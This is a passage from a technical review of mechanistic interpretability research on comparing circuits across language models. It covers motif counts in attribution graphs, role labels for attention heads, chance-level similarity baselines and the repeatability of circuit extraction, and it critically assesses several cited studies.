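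The analysis covers 99 graphs with 24 to 433 nodes, from prompts in nine categories such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. For each graph, it compares the counts of all 16 three-node patterns (13 connected and three with at least one unconnected node) with those in 1,000 random graphs. In all 99 graphs, feed-forward loops were more common than in the random graphs, with a mean z-score of 25.7. Chains were more common in 97% of the graphs, with a mean z-score of 19.8.

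The comparisons between profiles, all measured by cosine similarity, were:

| What differs | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The model (Claude Haiku, Gemma 2 2B or Qwen3-4B), on one prompt | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| The category of task | 0.90 to 0.998 |
| The method of learning features, on 21 prompts in Claude Haiku | 0.98 |
| The threshold for keeping edges, on one graph | 0.84 to 0.99 |

According to the post, the cross-model result suggests that the dominance of feed-forward loops is not specific to one model. That may be true, but it is not evidence that the three models handle the prompt in the same way. Arithmetic, creative writing and factual recall surely require different computations, yet their profiles are nearly identical. In a test with shuffled task labels, no two categories were significantly more alike than random groups of graphs. The random groups were closer to the overall average than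 the task categories were, which hints at a small difference between tasks. A measure that barely separates these tasks would probably give two models a high similarity score even if they used quite different mechanisms.

Similarities are also lower between models than between tasks, but this doesn't show that models differ more. The cross-model values compare single graphs, while the task values apparently compare averages over many graphs, which evens out the differences between individual prompts. The last row of the table gives a better idea of the noise. Changing the threshold for a single graph from one model can alter its profile as much as switching to another model does.

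A more useful test would run many prompts through each model. If two models' graphs for the same prompt were clearly more alike than their graphs for different prompts, the profile would contain information about the task that carries over between models. Banerjee and colleagues made the same comparison for image classifiers.

A more basic problem is that some of the z-scores should be undefined. The post says that its random graphs keep the edges pointing from earlier to later layers, so they cannot contain two-way edges or cycles, and the attribution graphs cannot contain them either. Yet the post reports that five patterns with two-way edges are strongly depleted, with mean z-scores of −15 to −17, and that three-node cycles are depleted in 98% of the graphs. This is possible only if the random graphs contained these patterns. Even the standard method would not have created two-way edges,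 because for three-node patterns it preserves the number of two-way edges at each node, as Milo and colleagues explain in their supplement.

The error, if it is one, affects the main results too. In an acyclic graph, any three nodes that are all connected to one another form a feed-forward loop. If the random graphs can have cycles and two-way edges, some of their triangles form other patterns instead. This leaves fewer feed-forward loops in the random graphs and probably inflates the z-score of 25.7, so the true excess of these loops could be much smaller.

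The impossible patterns also make all the profiles look more alike. The five two-way patterns account for about 55% of the sum of squares of the seven mean z-scores given here, so two graphs that agreed on those five and had nothing else in common would still have a similarity of around 0.55. The post reports that 11 of the 16 patterns differ significantly between task categories, but only six of the 16 can occur in an acyclic graph. At least five of the 11 differences therefore involve patterns that no attribution graph contains, and those differences can only come from the random graphs.

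Even a corrected profile might be rather coarse. In *The local topology of dynamical network models for biology*, the significance profiles of 71 biological network models fell into just two classes.

The individual loops may be more informative than their counts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the post describes two strong feed-forward loops that start from the same feature, which promotes naming a capital. One leads to features for the answer "Austin", and all its edges are positive. The other leads to later features for capitals in general, and its direct edge is negative, so the first feature partly suppresses the last. A count does not distinguish these two loops because it does not include their features or the signs of their edges.

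### Do pattern counts predict what a network does?

Pattern counts could still be useful if they were related to a network's behaviour. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's graphlet counts contained some information about the type of corruption in the prompts, and two other studies from 2026 relate pattern counts more directly to performance.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, built attribution graphs for Llama-3 8B Instruct as it answered questions using retrieved documents in its prompt. They used three sets of questions, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each, and merged the features by token to make the graphs easier to compare. On all three sets, the graphs for correct answers had a smaller share of node triples with no edges and a larger share of what Guo and colleagues call branch triads.

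Both differences are hard to interpret. The graphs for correct answers were also denser, and a denser graph has fewer unconnected triples however its nodes are wired. In a random graph, raising the share of connected pairs from 10% to 12% lowers the share of unconnected triples from 73% to 68%. A degree-preserving null model would have corrected for this, but Guo and colleagues compared raw shares. They also define a branch triad as two nodes that point to a third (a fan-in) but later interpret it as one node passing information to several others (a fan-out).

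They then trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether an answer was correct. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% better than when the model was asked to judge its own answer. The classifier also received the edge weights, the type of each node and several other measures of the graph's shape, and the main results do not separate the contribution of the triads from that of these other inputs. The result supports the idea that attribution graphs contain information about errors, but it is weak evidence that pattern counts in particular do.

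The most systematic evidence comes from much smaller networks. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four artificial neurons on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four binary inputs. Each function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every combination of inputs. They tried to predict what share of the functions each wiring could learn perfectly. The number of connections alone predicted this share poorly, while the counts of all 16 three-node patterns predicted it almost perfectly.

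The near-perfect prediction is less impressive than it sounds. Many of the 4,096 wirings are the same graph with the neurons renumbered, and only 218 are structurally different. Talpir and Schneidman appear to have split the full set at random into training and test halves. If so, nearly every wiring in the test half had a renumbered copy in the training half, with identical pattern counts. Three-node patterns also describe most of the structure of a graph with only four nodes.

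The study also measures how many functions a wiring could learn with suitable weights, not which function a trained network computes. Two circuits with the same wiring could compute entirely different functions.

The counts of connections, two-way edges and three-node cycles gave most of the predictive power of the full set of patterns. The main difficulty in applying this result to transformers is that their circuits have no cycles or two-way edges, so two of these three counts are always zero. In larger networks of up to 100 neurons, adding three-node cycles improved performance, and random acyclic networks did poorly at every size and density. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that cycles act as a short-term memory.

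## What does comparing the roles of components show?

Pattern counts ranked circuit B clearly above its rewired version only when the nodes had role labels. The invented pair came with these labels, but in a real model researchers have to work out what each component does before they can label it. A component's role is what it does according to a stated test, such as whether an attention head attends to the previous token.

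Comparing roles brings in function, so the comparison is no longer purely structural. There is good reason to include function, since Trott considers it the one kind of correspondence that two circuits need to count as the same. But the result then depends on the tests as well as the circuits, and two circuits can look alike just because the tests are crude.

### How a component gets a role

Researchers usually begin by scoring every head for each role on a list. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* collects scores from earlier work, including these:

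- The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one before it.
- The induction score uses a random sequence that appears twice in a row. It is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.
- The duplicate-token score uses a similar repeated text, but measures attention to the earlier occurrence itself.
- The copy score identifies mover heads. It passes the model's early representation of a name through the matrices that determine what the head writes, then converts the result into a score for every token. The copy score is the share of names that end up among the top five tokens.
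- The succession score applies a similar calculation to items such as "3" or "Tuesday". It is the share of cases in which the head favours the next item in the series over all the other items tested.

The scores for previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads measure where a head attends, while the copy and succession scores measure what it would write if it attended to the right place. A head could score highly on either kind of measure and still contribute nothing to a particular task.

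The next step is to turn the scores into a description of the circuit, either by applying a threshold to each head's score or by adding up the scores for each role over all the heads in the circuit. The study counts a head as a mover head if its copy score is above 10%, but acknowledges that such thresholds can be arbitrary. A sum needs no threshold and gives stronger heads more weight, but 50 heads with a score of 0.02 count as much as one head with a score of 1. Sums for different roles are also hard to compare, because a copy score is a share of names and an induction score is a share of attention.

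The last step is a causal check, usually by path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the change in one head's output reaches only chosen receivers, such as the mover heads. For some roles, the check is part of the definition. Inhibition heads, for example, steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. A head counts as one only if removing its signal reduces how strongly the model favors the right name and shifts the mover heads' attention from that name to the repeated one.

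### Role profiles and role graphs

Once the heads have roles, one simple way to compare circuits is by their role profiles. A circuit's role profile is the share of its components, or of their measured importance, that belongs to each role. In circuit A, previous-token, induction and mover heads each make up 1/3 of the heads. In circuit B, their shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The total variation distance between these profiles is 0.13.

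The role graph merges all components with the same role into one node. It has an edge from one role to another if any component with the first role feeds any component with the second. If the MLP block is a node of its own, both circuits have the same six edges:

- embedding → previous-token
- previous-token → induction
- induction → mover
- mover → output
- mover → MLP
- MLP → output

The role graphs are therefore identical, which agrees with the impression that A and B have the same design. The rewiring of B adds a seventh edge to its role graph, previous-token → mover, which lowers the IoU with circuit A to 6/7, or 0.86. The role profile doesn't change, because B still has the same heads.

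Merging components that share a role discards information. A circuit with ten mover heads gives the same role graph as a circuit with one, if the heads connect to the same roles. The graph doesn't show whether B's two previous-token heads each do half the work or either could do all of it. It also doesn't distinguish strong connections from weak ones.

Suppose knocking out each group of heads shows that previous-token, induction and mover heads account for 30%, 30% and 40% of the total effect in circuit A, but 10%, 60% and 30% in circuit B. The total variation distance between these importance-weighted profiles is 0.30, more than twice the value for head counts, although the role graphs are still identical.

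These weights should come from knocking out all the heads that share a role together. If either of B's previous-token heads can do the job alone, knocking them out one at a time will have almost no effect, and the role will seem unimportant.

Merging can also produce a cycle, even though circuits are acyclic. If an induction head fed a previous-token head in a later layer, the role graph would have edges in both directions between the two roles. Methods that assume an acyclic graph would then not apply.

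### One model family at different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* used EAP-IG to extract circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. Each circuit was the smallest one found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The study then added up the role scores of the attention heads in the circuits.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began to act as a mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role near the end of training, while a head in layer 11 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks did not drop when this happened.

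The study divided the recipient-naming circuit into three stages to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. Induction and duplicate-token heads pass information about which name occurred twice to the inhibition heads. The inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from that name. The mover heads then raise the score of the right name, while copy-suppression heads lower the scores of words already in the prompt.

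At each stage, the study used path patching to measure the effect of the heads with the expected roles as a share of the effect of all heads that could contribute. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task, so it is not part of this comparison.)

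The only difference in the roles themselves was that the 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, although others did. This circuit has four of the five connections described above between roles and to the output. Counting only those connections, its role graph has an IoU of 4/5 with one that has all five, which is high for models whose individual heads have no names in common.

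The agreement is weaker when GPT-2 small is included. Its copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name and hurt performance, whereas those in the Pythia models lower the score of the wrong name and help performance. The role and its edge to the output are the same in both cases and only the sign of the effect differs, so a role graph should record whether each role raises or lowers the right answer's score.

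All the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, which makes them an easy case. The study also warns that more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

### Tests in other model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from three families on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. The corrupted prompts swapped the two numbers, which reversed the answer. Bhardia and colleagues then restored each head's output from the clean prompt and measured how much of the change in the model's answer this undid.

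| Model | Layer of the strongest head | Relative depth | Its effect | Strongest effect of any other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 of 42 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

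They concluded that two heads in the same layer write the signal for "greater than" in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and that a single head writes it in the other two Qwen models. A role graph would merge each pair of heads, so it would not show this difference.

The evidence that these heads create the signal comes from plots of the residual stream along its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, prompts with the answer "Yes" and prompts with the answer "No" overlapped before the heads' layer and separated after it. In Llama and Gemma, they began to separate earlier, around layers 13 and 18. The strongest heads there seem to amplify an existing signal, and Bhardia and colleagues infer that many components produce it.

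The contrast between model families is plausible but less sharp than the paper suggests. The paper describes the top heads in Llama and Gemma as not standing out clearly from the rest, yet Llama's top head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the plots, which can easily miss a signal outside the two directions they show. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream would better test whether the answer is already present in the Qwen models before these heads act.

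The connections between roles are also better documented in some Qwen models than in others. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds both comparison heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. A head in layer 15 of Qwen3-1.7B does the same, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, the strongest connections listed have effects of only 0.06 and 0.02. Connections were not traced in Llama or Gemma because there was no clear set of heads to start from, so those models have no role graph to compare with Qwen's.

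*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports more agreement between families. Its test sequences consist of chunks with the same random tokens in different orders. The token *c* might precede *a* in one chunk and *b* in another, so an induction head that attends equally to every token that has followed *c* will not predict the next token well.

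All the models Saanum and colleagues tested had some induction heads that learned to attend to what followed the current token in the right kind of chunk. They call these adaptive induction heads, and found them in later layers than induction heads that ignored the context. Heads with a second role, called context-matching heads, carry information about whether the current chunk is of the same kind as the previous one. A head got this label if a simple classifier could read that information from its output with more than 85% accuracy.

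In three Qwen2.5 models, knocking out the context-matching heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy and made the induction heads worse at choosing the right context. Knocking out the same number of random heads did much less damage. Saanum and colleagues repeated the main tests in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They found both roles in all four models, with the induction heads again depending on the context-matching heads.

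This is good evidence that one connection between roles recurs across model families. It doesn't show that the whole circuits are alike, because the study looked for particular roles and didn't compare how many heads had each role or what else the circuits contained.

The two studies may also have reached different conclusions because they used different standards. Saanum and colleagues put every head above a cut-off into one group, so a role spread over many heads still counted as the same role. Bhardia and colleagues counted a spread-out signal as a different design. By Saanum and colleagues' looser standard, Llama and Gemma might share a number-comparison role with the Qwen models but use more components to perform it.

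### When the attention pattern is misleading

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (a single-author preprint) argues that a task often does not depend on the heads with the expected attention pattern. It compares three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP blocks are divided into specialized parts and each token passes through only some of them.

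Besides recipient naming and the later-year task, the study tested whether models could continue a series, such as the days of the week, and recall which of two people lives in which city. It selected groups of heads by attention pattern, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from replacing random heads in the same layers. The "task-specific" heads in the table are those that attend most strongly to the place in the prompt that should matter for the task, such as the starting year.

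| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient naming | previous-token, −82 | inhibition, −32 | mover, −18 |
| Later year | task-specific, −69 | task-specific, −1 | previous-token, −6 |
| Next in a series | task-specific, −38 | task-specific, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| Who lives where | task-specific after filtering, −16 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

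*The most important group of heads in each model, with the change in accuracy in percentage points after its removal.*

In recipient naming, the models prefer the right name almost equally reliably but depend most on three different kinds of head. The study's general claim, that no two of the 12 cells have the same main kind of head with a comparable effect, seems too strong. On the last task, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, and removing those heads reduces each model's accuracy by about two fifths.

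Some other entries also need careful interpretation. In OLMo, the task-specific heads for continuing a series are all in layer 0, and removing random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average. For the later-year task, removing OLMo's task-specific heads barely changed its accuracy but clearly weakened its preference for valid years, so measuring accuracy alone would miss this effect.

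Mover heads in Pythia 1B are the clearest example of a misleading attention pattern. One of them attends about 20 times as much to the right name as to the wrong one, yet removing the five heads where this pattern was strongest raised accuracy by 7 points. This appears to contradict *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which found working mover heads in the recipient-naming circuits of Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

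Differences in method could explain much of the conflict. That study identified mover heads by what they write, while the later one used only where they attend. The earlier study's 70% share also sums absolute effects, including those of copy-suppression heads, so opposing effects do not cancel out. It measured direct effects on the output, whereas later components can compensate when heads are removed. There are also signs of redundancy. Removing Pythia 1B's mover heads alone did no harm, but removing them together with the inhibition heads lowered performance by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the inhibition heads alone.

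Another problem is that one head can fit several roles. Most heads in these models attend mainly to the first token of the prompt (54% in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo). A profile that gave each head only its strongest role would mostly count these heads and give little information about the task.

The city task shows that such heads cannot simply be excluded either. In Pythia 1B, four of the five task-specific heads attended mainly to the first token, and removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Excluding heads of this kind from the selection gave a new group whose removal did hurt performance. In OLMo, all five task-specific heads attended mainly to the first token, but removing them lowered accuracy by 27 points, so the same filter would have excluded heads that the model relies on for the task.

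The study had only one trained copy of each model, so it cannot tell differences between architectures from ordinary variation between training runs.

### Merging by token position

Researchers can also merge components without deciding what each one does. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, grouped connections by the token positions they join. They trained three copies of a small 10-layer transformer, each from different random starting weights, to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given the number 255, base 16 and digit position 0, the model should answer 15. The three copies averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

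They searched each model for a small set of attention routes that was enough for most of this performance. Each route leads from one token position to another in a particular layer. These sets of routes, or circuits, reached 93.4% accuracy on average without the other routes. Merging a circuit's routes across layers gives a graph of relations between positions, such as "from the digit position to the first output token".

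These merged graphs were nearly identical. The three circuits shared 17 of the 18 relations found in any of them, an IoU of 0.94. Two circuits had all 18, and the third lacked the one from the base's tens digit to the first output token. The result was fairly stable when Darade and Thorat varied the search thresholds. In 21 of 27 checks, the circuit contained all 17 shared relations.

This is the strongest agreement between separately trained models in any of the role comparisons, but it comes from the coarsest merging, under which two circuits can share a relation even if it runs through different layers. Some agreement is also unavoidable, since any working circuit has to bring the number, the base and the digit position to the output. Where these three meet is more informative, and in all three models they took mostly separate routes and came together only at the output.

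The method would also work for models with different architectures, provided they split the prompt into the same tokens. The study of billion-parameter models met this condition by choosing words that are single tokens in all three models. It would be harder with ordinary text, where prompts differ in length and wording.

Darade and Thorat's other main result is a warning about assigning roles by decoding. A natural way to solve the task is to divide the number by a power of the base and then round down. A linear readout could recover the quotient almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.96) from the activations at the token for the digit position, but this does not establish that this part of the model computes the quotient and passes it on.

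They tested this by replacing what the output tokens read from that position with values from another prompt. When the two prompts differed only in the number or only in the base, the answer never changed, even though the quotients generally differed. When the prompts differed in the digit position, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output tokens were therefore reading the digit position rather than the quotient.

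The same doubt applies to context-matching heads, which Saanum and colleagues identified by decoding. Their knockouts show that the heads matter for the task, but not that the induction heads use the information the classifier found.

### What the list of roles leaves out

Most of the roles come from earlier studies, often of GPT-2 small. A head that does something new gets no label, even if it is important, and a familiar label can describe only part of what a head does. One of Saanum and colleagues' context-matching heads always attends to the previous token, so it would be labeled a previous-token head under the usual roles. When they knocked it out, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but mostly stopped selecting those from the right context.

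The profile changes when heads are sorted by a different list of roles. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used eight functions from cognitive science, including retrieval, recalling knowledge, calculation and inference. They trained a classifier to predict the function of a reasoning step from the heads' activations, then selected the heads that contributed most to each prediction. They found 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 35 and 98 in Llama-3.2-3B.

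The two models look more alike when each role is measured as a share of all heads. Calculation heads make up 5.8% of heads in the larger model and 5.2% in the smaller, and inference heads make up 13.6% and 14.6%. But this comparison is useful only if the labels describe what the heads do, and some of Ma and colleagues' knockouts cast doubt on that. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the calculation heads left 80% of calculation answers essentially unchanged, while suppressing random heads left 70% unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads changed slightly more of the knowledge-recall answers than suppressing the recall heads did, although the recall heads had the larger effect on another of their measures. A causal check should therefore compare each role with other roles as well as with random heads.

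The threshold matters most when a single head fills a role. Suppose the induction head in circuit A scores just below the threshold and is excluded. A's role graph loses two of its six edges, and its IoU with circuit B's falls from 1 to 0.67. If one of B's two previous-token heads is excluded instead, B's role graph stays the same. The comparison is therefore more sensitive to the threshold for small circuits than for large ones with several heads per role.

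It seems better to put unlabelled heads in a separate category than to leave them out. In this example, that lowers the IoU further, to 4/8, and raises the total variation between the role profiles from 0.20 to 0.33. Both changes indicate less similarity, but they reflect the fact that the role of one of A's heads is unknown. The Pythia study's causal shares are useful because they also show how much is unknown. If the labelled heads account for just over half of the effect at some stage, components without a known role account for nearly half, and two circuits with matching role graphs could differ greatly in those components.

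The largest gap in comparing roles is MLP blocks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked roles for only two of its four tasks, because the circuits for the other two, subject-verb agreement and pronoun choice, consist mainly of MLP blocks, which had no established roles. Bhardia and colleagues got a little further by looking at neurons inside the blocks. In Qwen2.5-3B, one comparison head mainly feeds a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other mainly feeds one that promotes "No". Few circuits have labels that detailed. In Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for Gemma 2 2B, a profile of head roles would describe only about one component in 15, because the rest are MLP blocks.

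## How much similarity comes from chance or from the extraction procedure?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated circuits score and how repeated extractions of the same circuit score. Unrelated circuits usually score above 0 because random selections overlap to some degree, and coarse labels make them overlap much more. Extracting the same circuit twice from the same model rarely gives a score of 1, since the result depends on the sample of prompts and on details of the method. A score of 0.6 between two models could therefore be no better than chance, or about as high as the extraction method allows.

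### Chance overlap between exact sets

Suppose two circuits are random selections from the same components, and each contains a share *p* of them. A given component is in both circuits with probability *p*² and in at least one with probability 2*p* − *p*². The IoU expected by chance is therefore *p*²/(2*p* − *p*²) = *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.026 for circuits with 5% of the components, 0.053 for 10% and 0.18 for 30%.

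If two circuits differ in size and contain shares *p* and *q* of the components, the chance level is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved this formula for species that occur independently of one another on a set of islands, and the mathematics is the same for components. Hanna and colleagues' median IoU of 0.11 between tasks is far above chance, although it looks low. By the formula, two random circuits with 0.71% and 3.00% of the edges, the average sizes for two of their tasks, would have an IoU of about 0.006.

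The average score expected by chance is not enough for judging small circuits, because one or two shared components change the score a lot. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares sets of ten attention heads and uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of shared heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and two random sets of ten share three or more of them only about 2% of the time. Three shared heads give an IoU of 3/17, or 0.18, which would therefore be fairly good evidence of a real overlap. For two sets of 50 heads, the same score would be slightly below the chance level of 0.21.

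Researchers sometimes subtract one circuit from another before comparing, for example to remove whatever a control task also uses. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) derives the chance level of similarity for this case. If a circuit covers a share *p* of the model, subtracting an independent random set of the same size leaves a share *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 5%, this lowers the chance level only from 0.026 to 0.024.

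### Coarse labels raise the chance level

These formulas assume that the two circuits' components have names in common. Chance overlap is much higher with the coarse labels that different architectures share. Suppose there are four depth bins and two component types, and a random component is equally likely to get any of the eight resulting labels. The probability that a given label is missing from a random circuit of 40 components is (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 0.005. About 93% of the time, all eight labels appear in both of two such circuits, so their set IoU is exactly 1 whatever the circuits do. The chance level of the multiset IoU is lower, but still about 0.62.

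In real models, some labels are more common than others. Each quarter of GPT-2 small has 36 heads but only three MLP blocks, so a random circuit of 40 components has no component with a given MLP label about 41% of the time. This lowers the chance level of the set IoU to about 0.74, which is still high for unrelated circuits. Simulating random circuits from the actual models is safer than relying on a formula.

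The same check weakens the case that the invented circuits A and B are similar. Their multiset node IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. If we move each component to a random layer but keep the number of heads and MLP blocks in each circuit (three heads and one MLP block in A, five heads and one MLP block in B), the average score is 0.31. About 7% of these random pairs reach 0.67.

### What should the random circuits keep?

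A stricter null model generates random circuits that have more in common with the real ones. If the real circuits still score higher on similarity than the random ones, the result supports a more specific claim.

| Null model | What the random circuits keep | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Size-matched | The number of components or edges | The circuits are more alike than arbitrary selections of that size |
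| Matched by type and layer | Also the number of heads and MLP blocks in each layer | The circuits are alike in more than where their parts lie |
| Weighted by attribution score | The size, with high-scoring items more likely to be chosen | The final selections agree more than the two models' scores already imply |

Almost any two real circuits will score as more similar than random circuits of the same sizes, because extraction methods tend to select most of the MLP blocks and to favour certain layers. Matching the random circuits to the real ones by component type and layer removes this advantage. This stricter comparison is useful only for measures that also depend on something else, such as edges, kernels or roles. Binned node overlap depends only on type and layer, so the matched random circuits get exactly the same score as the real ones.

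Weighting the null by attribution score can hide real similarity. If both models give high scores to the same few groups of edges, that agreement may be the similarity the comparison is meant to measure, but the weighted null already includes it. A similarity score no higher than this null therefore means that the selected edges show no similarity beyond what the attribution scores already share, though the models may still have structure in common.

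*A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* gives the example of bold animals that have more associates than a null model predicts. If the null model ignores location, the excess could come from the animals' behaviour or from where they live. If the null model keeps each animal's location, location cannot explain the excess. For circuits, the number of layers that an edge spans is a comparable confounder. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* addresses the equivalent problem in brain networks by supplementing degree-preserving rewiring with a second null model that also roughly preserves connection length.

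One random draw is not enough, whichever null researchers choose. To test what a set of heads does, *Inherited Heads* (2026) steered an audio model with five random sets of 29 heads, all matched by layer to the set under study. Accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650 across the five random sets. Measuring random overlap takes much less computation than a steering experiment, so researchers have little reason to use fewer than a thousand draws.

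### Repeated extraction sets a ceiling

The upper reference point is the similarity between repeated extractions for the same task from the same model. If two extractions from one model have an IoU of only 0.6, and two different models score 0.55, little of the dissimilarity can be attributed to differences between the models.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, by how much attention they send to the part of an image that a question is about. They kept the top 100. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, which is the ceiling that sampling noise puts on the overlap. Changing the collection of images left a median of 84 heads in common, changing the type of question left 55, and reading the attention from different token positions left 49. Sampling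 noise therefore explains hardly any of these drops.

Circuits are usually less repeatable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used recipient naming, subject-verb agreement and the later-year task. Averaged over models and tasks, the IoU between two circuits' edges was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, 0.79 when they generated new datasets, and 0.56 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping). Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

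Resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than generating new ones. This is probably in part because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones, so it works like a smaller dataset. Circuits are unstable in the first place because an edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With the faster EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

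They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean IoU over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Their own circuits fall short of this on average, but they may be unusually hard to reproduce. The bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on an average of 44% of prompts, and the instruction-tuned Llama circuits whose sizes the paper lists have only 3 to 33 edges. Larger and more faithful circuits could well be more repeatable.

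The ceiling also depends on the method and the unit of comparison:

- *CircuitKIT* (2026) applied EAP-IG to whole components instead of edges in several model families and found an IoU of 0.80 to 0.92 between random seeds.
- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. A method called CEAP gave more consistent circuits than EAP-IG at a similar level of faithfulness.
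- *Certified Circuits* (2026) reached 0.973 between seeds in image classifiers with a procedure designed for stability.
- *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), also about image models, found that edges from attention heads were the least stable, and that larger datasets made circuits more stable.

A high ceiling does not prove that the method finds the right components, because a method that always returned the same MLP blocks would be perfectly repeatable. Repeating one method also does not show how much the results depend on the choice of method. The results of Li and Subramani's two methods overlapped by only 0.23 on the same tasks and models.

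Even an extraction method with no obvious random element can produce different circuits from the same model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order in which the ACDC algorithm visits the heads within each layer, and the resulting circuits differed substantially. That order normally follows the head numbers, so two models that differ only in how their heads are numbered could yield different ACDC circuits.

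### Dense and sparse models trained on proofs

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives the fullest example of a comparison with baselines and repeated extractions. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks need one proof rule, and five combine several. They trained a dense model, with no restriction on its weights, and a sparse one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. After reinforcement learning, both kinds of model solved over 90% of the problems.

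Sheng and Fu mainly compared groups of edges. Each group contains edges in the same layer that join the same types of component and have the same relation to the circuits for the single-rule tasks. For each task, they added up the edge scores in each group and calculated the IoU of the two models' top ten groups. They did the same for the top ten attention heads.

| Comparison | IoU | Size-matched baseline |
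|---|---|---|
| Edge groups, dense and sparse models | 0.163 | 0.126 |
| Heads, ties broken in a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Heads, ranking without ties | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Edge groups, repeated extraction, dense model | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.60 |
| Edge groups, repeated extraction, sparse model | 0.78–0.80 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Edge groups before reinforcement learning, 8 layers | 0.14–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
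| Edge groups before reinforcement learning, 4 layers | 0.40–0.41 | 0.38–0.39 |

Whether the top edge groups agree more than chance would predict depends on the null model. The similarity score for the lists of top groups is 0.163, which is higher than the baseline of 0.126 from random selections of the same size (*p* = 0.04), but not clearly higher than the baseline of 0.155 from random draws weighted by each model's scores (*p* = 0.32). The result was similar on problems that the models narrowly failed, with a score of 0.142 against a weighted baseline of 0.137.

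The near-chance overlap is specific to the 75% sparse model, which Sheng and Fu had chosen in advance. When they compared the dense model with models that were 25%, 50% and 90% sparse, the scores were 0.287, 0.326 and 0.167, all above the weighted baselines of 0.215, 0.186 and 0.109.

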